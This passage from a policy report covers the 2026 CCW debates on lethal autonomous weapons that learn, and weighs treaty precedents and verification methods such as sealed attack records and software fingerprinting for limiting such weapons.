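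Singapore is right about the speed of air defence, but this does not make the clause on machine learning impractical, because a person who has no time to approve each shot can still approve a change in the system's targets before the next engagement. Israel's account of judgement also fits a fixed weapon better than one that keeps learning, because a designer who judged that a drone could recognise civilians well enough was judging the software as it was then.

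The ICRC took a middle position, arguing that humanitarian law does not necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, but does require them to control its effects in each attack. In its view, people therefore need all the measures in the draft, including limits on time and area and the ability to shut the weapon down, though the details will vary. Canada did not regard the measures as obligations that all apply together, and wanted states to choose among them according to the situation.

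Stop Killer Robots worried that the September draft had turned the measures into an "optional menu". It also criticised the new words "as feasible" in a paragraph on what people must consider when exercising judgement. Sri Lanka wanted to delete those words, fearing that an army in intense fighting could claim that monitoring its software was not feasible. The same argument could undermine the rule on machine learning, because an army under pressure has the most to gain from letting its drones adapt without waiting for approval. A government that regards the rule as optional could allow this.

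### What the chair and Türkiye put on record

According to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last evening that the group understood its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to depend on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or main function. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid the rules by calling a drone a reconnaissance aircraft if the drone could also select and attack targets by itself.

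The chair also distinguished between a particular group of targets that people have chosen, such as one formation of tanks, and a category of targets from which the software chooses. A drone that searches an area for any tank falls within the definition. In the hard case from the beginning, where a chosen formation scatters, the answer depends on whether the drone keeps to those tanks or starts looking for tanks in general.

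A definition based on capability is harder to apply to a weapon that learns, because its capabilities may change. A drone might leave the factory able to attack only a formation that an operator has marked, and later learn to find other vehicles. It would become a lethal autonomous weapon without anyone altering it, and its owners might not realise that the rules now applied.

Türkiye then recorded its understanding that nothing in the report should affect states' ability to pursue "legitimate research, development and industrial activities", or require them to share source code or training data. It also understood the clause on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person had already authorised.

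These are one government's views and do not bind the others, but the statement on research fits the texts, none of which restricts research. The refusal to share training data could matter more if states wanted to check each other's learning weapons. As for the clause on mission parameters, learning to navigate is usually harmless, but self-protection can include opening fire. If a patrol boat is allowed to protect itself and learns to treat every boat that turns towards it as a threat, Türkiye's reading could let it fire, even though no person decided that a turning boat was dangerous.

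### The ICRC's two additions

The ICRC considered the July draft a good enough basis for negotiations. In August it published its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which lists what it wanted the group to keep, including tests in "realistic and variable" environments. The ICRC also proposed two new rules.

One proposed rule would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of breaking the law, because it would have to recognise civilians, the wounded and soldiers who are surrendering. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups or criminals would acquire these weapons once they existed. The UN human rights office gave a similar warning before the November conference, according to Anews.

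This proposal matters most to anyone who wants to restrict experiments, because it would ban developing the weapons as well as using them, whether or not they learned. But the paper does not define "develop". On a broad reading, engineers could not train software to attack simulated soldiers, even if they only wanted to test defences against it. On a narrow reading, the ban would begin when somebody set out to build a weapon, and earlier simulations would remain legal. Negotiators would have to choose between those readings or add an exception for defensive research.

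The other proposed rule would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries them but no longer be one when the weapon strikes. A tank's status does not change in this way, so targeting it requires less judgment. The rule would also make dangerous learning easier to spot. If a drone approved for tanks began attacking buses, it would be breaking the rule whatever the buses had been carrying.

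Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit weapons that target people and any that people cannot meaningfully control. It wants the measures in the draft to become legal obligations. The campaign and the ICRC both treated the group's text as a minimum that states should build on.

### A large majority and a limited mandate

Before the September session, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to a count by Stop Killer Robots (2026). They included 66 parties to the CCW, or about 52% of the total, but under the consensus rule a majority could not start negotiations.

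The UN General Assembly decides by vote. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to five. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December. The ICRC cited this resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The resolution cannot oblige the CCW's parties to negotiate, and some of the 163 states that voted for it may not have joined the convention.

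Governments took very different positions before the CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years and could give the expert group a new task. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, records several of these positions.

Russia saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions. It argued that existing humanitarian law fully applies to weapons with AI, that each state should choose its own methods of control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It wanted the group to remain a place for discussion. Austria answered that more discussion would not settle questions still open after ten years of talks, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. China supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate acceptable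 to everyone. Britain wanted to build on the report and preserve the consensus behind it.

Russia is right that autonomous weapons are already subject to law, but Austria's argument is stronger for weapons that learn. Existing law does not settle how large a change to a weapon requires a new review, and lawyers and armed forces already give different answers. A shared rule on changes that software makes to itself would therefore add to existing law, even if it banned nothing that is lawful today. Whether autonomous weapons would reduce civilian harm depends on how well they perform, which Russia did not demonstrate in its statement.

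Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), one of the group's officials accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule to prevent progress. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

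The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker mandate. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* relays a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS that most countries wanted a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument. The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate.

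Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has until 2028 to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, though the secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

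Experts can still draft a complete text under a mandate to "develop" rather than "negotiate", so that change is a smaller concession than requiring them to agree on whether the text should be binding. Russia, the United States or any other party could block a recommendation on that question after two years of work, just as it could have blocked a stronger mandate in November.

Until states agree further, the mandate does not restrict experiments or deployment, and the clause on machine learning is not binding. What the text covers could still change in the next two years. Germany and Ireland have said that rules on manufacture and transfer belong in future work, and those rules would have to specify what a country may keep for training and countermeasures.

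## Could a limit on weapons experiments be verified?

Governments that agreed to limit experiments with learning weapons would want to know whether their rivals were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as the processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. How well verification works depends on what a treaty restricts. Earlier treaties mostly restricted things that people could detect, measure or find afterwards, and did not restrict most research.

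### Where earlier treaties drew the line

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground explosion. Before an explosion, states may still design and build nuclear weapons, model them on computers and carry out "subcritical" experiments, which stop short of a nuclear explosion (Federation of American Scientists, *Article I*). Evans, in *Remedying the Limitations of the CTBT*, treats the lack of a rule on subcritical and simulated tests as a limitation of the treaty.

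Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty considered banning preparations for a test, but rejected the idea as unnecessary, too hard to define, and too complicated and costly to verify. The United States also opposed it because it wanted to be able to resume testing if it ever left the treaty. The treaty therefore bans only explosions. China wanted an exemption for peaceful ones, but the negotiators refused because any nuclear explosion could bring military benefits. As a result, nobody has to prove why a state set one off. Purpose would matter much more in a rule about learning software, because a program that learns to find people from the air could guide either a rescue drone or an armed one.

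The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to laboratories by limiting quantities that inspectors can measure. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the rules for the most tightly controlled chemicals, which include nerve agents. A state may hold up to one tonne of them in total for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. It must normally make them at a single small plant, though it may make up to ten kilograms a year at one other site for protective work. It must declare a new plant at least 180 days before it opens, report on it every year, and accept inspections and monitoring instruments. No reaction vessel at the small plant may hold more than 100 litres, so inspectors can check the plant's capacity as well as its records. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for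 research or medicine are exempt from declarations and inspections.

Such limits work for nerve agents, because making more of them takes more ingredients and equipment, but not for software that anyone can copy.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons, but lets states keep a few to practise clearing them and to develop countermeasures. The Geneva chair borrowed this exception for his December 2025 draft. A background paper from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) gives the convention's limit as "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Most parties keep none, and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that six retain live munitions. Germany keeps the most, 4,851 submunitions, which is about one for every 37,000 that the parties have destroyed.

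People outside governments do much of the work of detecting breaches of this treaty. Many submunitions fail to explode and stay on the ground, where people can find and identify them. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) describes the campaigners' monitoring project as the treaty's verification mechanism in practice. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any party since states adopted the treaty in 2008. However, finding a weapon does not always show who fired it. For example, it was not possible to confirm who used cluster munitions in northern Mali in May 2026.

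The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), part of the CCW, prohibits using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, explains why the protocol does not ban making them. Ten states wanted to include production. Four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and the chairman agreed that the checks would have to be intrusive. Negotiators also dropped a proposed article committing states to consult each other about compliance, mainly for lack of time. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the protocol has no provisions for verification. A blinded soldier would not necessarily prove a breach, because the protocol allows for accidental blinding by lasers used for other purposes, such as measuring distance.

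### What outsiders could see

Training in simulation would be very hard to detect from outside the building where it took place. If one computer could simulate flight 1,000 times faster than real time (an invented figure), Centaur's 500,000 hours of training would take 500 hours on one machine or five hours on 100.

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns much larger projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that many ideal technical checks are not yet feasible, but that inspections by people with access to data centres could often replace them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes that AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters keep tamper-evident records, and that a jointly governed office receive reports on how they use their chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*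 (2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six layers of verification for large-scale AI. It warns that researchers have not yet worked out how to combine checks so that they cover each other's weaknesses without creating new ones.

These methods could suit a general-purpose model that an army used to plan attacks. They would probably miss the software in a small drone like the V2U, because engineers can retrain that kind of recognition network without a large data centre. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) offers the hypothesis that computing power may be a better guide to risk in military systems than in AI generally. If so, a treaty could be based on limiting it, but cheap drones that recognise targets are a reason to doubt the hypothesis.

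A trial on a range is easier to see. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing while they operate autonomously, and that a state would struggle to hide such a large programme. A satellite may show aircraft, targets and craters, but it will not show whether the software was learning or whether a person was flying the drone by radio. Trials of small drones also need little space. In the Ukrainian government's trial of guidance modules, each drone flew only two kilometres.

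Combat leaves more evidence, because the enemy can recover wrecked weapons. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) lists signs that a weapon acted autonomously, including reactions too fast for a person, more drones than operators could plausibly control, and flight logs or images from a recovered drone. The lack of a specialised AI chip is strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous, but finding one proves little. Encryption and self-destruct devices can defeat this kind of investigation.

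Fast reactions and control of a swarm don't show that a weapon learned in combat, since a fixed program can do both. A better clue would be two drones that left the factory with identical software but had different software when they crashed. Engineers might have updated one of them, so investigators would also need a record of the versions the army had released.

Software updates also undermine inspections before combat. Inspectors could find on Monday that a drone needs an operator's command to fire, and that night engineers could install software that removes this requirement. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously, so he wants investigators to check attacks afterwards.

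### Comparing the possible checks

The table compares five checks that states could adopt separately or together.

| Check | What it could catch | What it would miss | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared test sites | Large live trials anywhere else | Simulations and small trials | Where a state tests its weapons |
| Observers at trials | Trials that break agreed limits on distance or live ammunition | Learning that barely changes behaviour | How well the weapon performs and where it is weak |
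| Sealed records of attacks | Attacks without an operator; software that changed between attacks | Records that were false from the start | Details of some attacks, months later |
| Inspection of released software | Weapons that do not match a registered version | Software swapped before or after a visit | Little if inspectors only compare fingerprints, a great deal if they read the code |
| Exchange of review practice | A state with no serious procedure | Almost any deliberate breach | Procedures, but not results |

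Declared sites could follow the chemical weapons rules, with some changes. A state could not give 180 days' notice of every trial if its engineers retrained the software each week, so it would have to declare the range instead. Any live trial outside a declared range would then be a breach, and nobody would have to prove what the software was doing. An army could still use a declared range for a forbidden experiment, which is why observers would be needed.

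Altmann suggests that a treaty organisation should send observers to military exercises and inspect bases, though rival states could also inspect each other. Observers might notice learning from a change in performance. Suppose a drone hits its target 60% of the time and, a month later, after learning, 80% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual statistical standard, observers would need to watch about 80 attempts on each occasion. They would also find out how often the drone misses, which few armies would want to disclose. And the same improvement could have come from an ordinary update by engineers rather than from learning.

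#### Records sealed at the time of an attack

Gubrud and Altmann designed a more discreet method to show that a person ordered each attack.

1. The control station saves the video and data that the operator sees, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. Software turns this record into a short digital fingerprint, called a hash. If anyone later alters even one bit of the record, the fingerprint will no longer match.
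3. A "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are public, stores the fingerprint and the time. The station also sends them to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires.
4. The army keeps the full record, and inspectors periodically collect only the fingerprints.
5. Months later, the treaty organisation asks for the records of some attacks and checks them against the fingerprints.

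A command sent after the weapon fired cannot have caused the shot. The fingerprints alone reveal nothing useful to an enemy. Altmann adds that a weapon that destroys itself could send its data to the control station before impact. A drone without a radio, like the later V2Us, could neither receive a command nor send its data, so its owner could not prove that a person controlled the attack.

The same records could help to detect learning if each included a fingerprint of the weapon's software. If the fingerprint changed between two attacks and the army had not registered an update, the weapon probably changed itself. The fingerprint would have to cover the weapon's stored data as well as its program, since either can affect what it does.

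The organisation would not need to see every record. Suppose an army's drones make 200 attacks, and in ten of them the software had changed without permission. If investigators ask for 20 records at random, they have about a 66% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. With 40 records, the chance rises to about 90%. The army would not know in advance which records the investigators would choose, and could keep the other 160 secret.

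A sealed record can still be false if an army feeds fake video into the recorder, or has the weapon report the fingerprint of its approved software while running something else. Altmann says researchers still need to study how states might cheat, and to develop and test the equipment. He expects the extra cost to be negligible, partly because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks.

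#### Inspecting versions without reading them

Inspectors can check whether software has changed without reading it, by comparing its fingerprint with the one the state registered. This makes a ban on learning in service easier to verify than a ban on autonomy, because a program that has not changed since its release has not learned, whatever it was built to do. Inspecting the code for an autonomous mode would be far more intrusive, and Altmann expects armed forces to reject it.

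*AI Verification*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes protecting inspected software in this way. It also proposes physical checks of whether a weapon contains AI chips and which parts they control. For example, a chip that steers a drone but isn't connected to the bomb release cannot drop a bomb, however much it learns. Inspectors could see this from the wiring, but they would also see how the army had built the drone.

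An army could let its drones learn for a month and restore the registered version the night before an inspection. Inspections at short notice would make this harder, and so would the sealed records, because they would show which software was running during each attack. The two checks would therefore work better together. Neither would cover a secret stock of unregistered drones.

#### Comparing procedures

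States could also exchange information about how they review weapons, as some already do. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a voluntary international consortium that would write shared standards for testing military AI. Each government would carry out validation with its own personnel, without disclosing sensitive details. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* considers self-verification inadequate for military systems and calls for checks by several parties.

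Self-checking would do little to expose a government that wanted to cheat. Shared standards would still help governments that mean to comply but interpret the rules differently. If one army retests its drones after every update and another only after a "substantial" one, both may believe they are following the same rule. A consortium could agree on a number, such as the largest permitted change in the rate at which the software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones.

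### Is a rule worthless if nobody can check it?

The argument for verification is that a country that secretly keeps a banned weapon may be able to defeat one that has kept its promise. Fear of this gives even an honest government a reason to cheat. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Altmann quotes, called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but it also recommended looking for ways to verify it.

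A weapons ban without inspections can be broken in secret. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and secretly ran a large biological weapons programme. Governments later tried to add a verification protocol to the convention, but the attempt failed in 2001.

Arms control agreements also often lack verification. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no form of oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Most experience with verification comes from nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in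 the rest of arms control since the Second World War. These two cover chemical weapons and conventional forces in Europe, and states have abandoned the second.

Wan and colleagues regard agreements without enforcement as fragile, but they count how many agreements lack oversight, not how often states break them. Verification does not guarantee that a treaty will last. The treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles had inspections but collapsed in 2019. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

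Those who think norms can work without inspection point to bans that states usually respect. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and blinding lasers. The laser ban influenced what governments built even though it did not cover production. In 1995 the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. A report by Human Rights Watch and a letter from 51 members of Congress led the Pentagon to change its policy without any inspection, and the Army cancelled the programme just before states adopted the ban.

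However, these are fairly easy cases. Armies that gave up blinding lasers could keep the lasers they valued for aiming and measuring distance. Gubrud and Altmann themselves expect some autonomous weapons to be so useful that states might secretly prepare autonomous modes for drones they declare to be under human control.

The record on cluster munitions is also less reassuring than it looks, because the states that joined the ban were probably those most willing to give the weapons up. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, which have not joined it, all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Human Rights Watch. Wan and colleagues argue that the treaty has damaged the reputations of such users, but they do not measure how much restraint this has produced. Lithuania openly withdrew from the treaty in March 2025 instead of breaking it, which at least gave other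 countries a warning that secret cheating would not have given.

Whether a norm is enough depends partly on how much a government would gain by breaking it. Suppose a government would gain 10 points by cheating and lose 50 if caught. It has no reason to cheat if the chance of being caught is above 20%. If it would gain 40 points, that chance would have to be above 80% to deter it. If learning in combat typically saved an army only two days of testing, as in the decoy example, even patchy checks might deter most governments from allowing it. They would be much less likely to deter a government that believed learning weapons would win it a war. Kallenborn expects investigations after the fact to support norms and discourage the worst violations, but not to stop every use of autonomous weapons.

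The demand for perfect verification can also be an excuse. Altmann notes that governments have sometimes called a treaty unverifiable to avoid arguing openly against arms control. Verification was a major issue when the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999. The National Academies then studied the technical questions for the government and reported in 2002 and 2012, but the United States still has not ratified the treaty. Better sensors could not satisfy senators who opposed the ban for other reasons. *When the world's at stake* points out that a country that leads in AI may likewise refuse monitoring to keep its lead.

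The Geneva experts could discuss verification under their new mandate, but agreement would be difficult to reach in the CCW. Anews reports that procedural disagreements at the November conference prevented even a review of how states were implementing the CCW's existing rules. Wan and colleagues would rather have willing states negotiate outside the CCW, as they did on cluster munitions, with a deadline and the option of voting. The United States, Russia and China might stay out, as they did then. Altmann suggests a smaller step that would not need a treaty. States could voluntarily start sealing records of their own attacks and give the fingerprints to an intermediary they trust, who could later confirm that a disputed recording was authentic.
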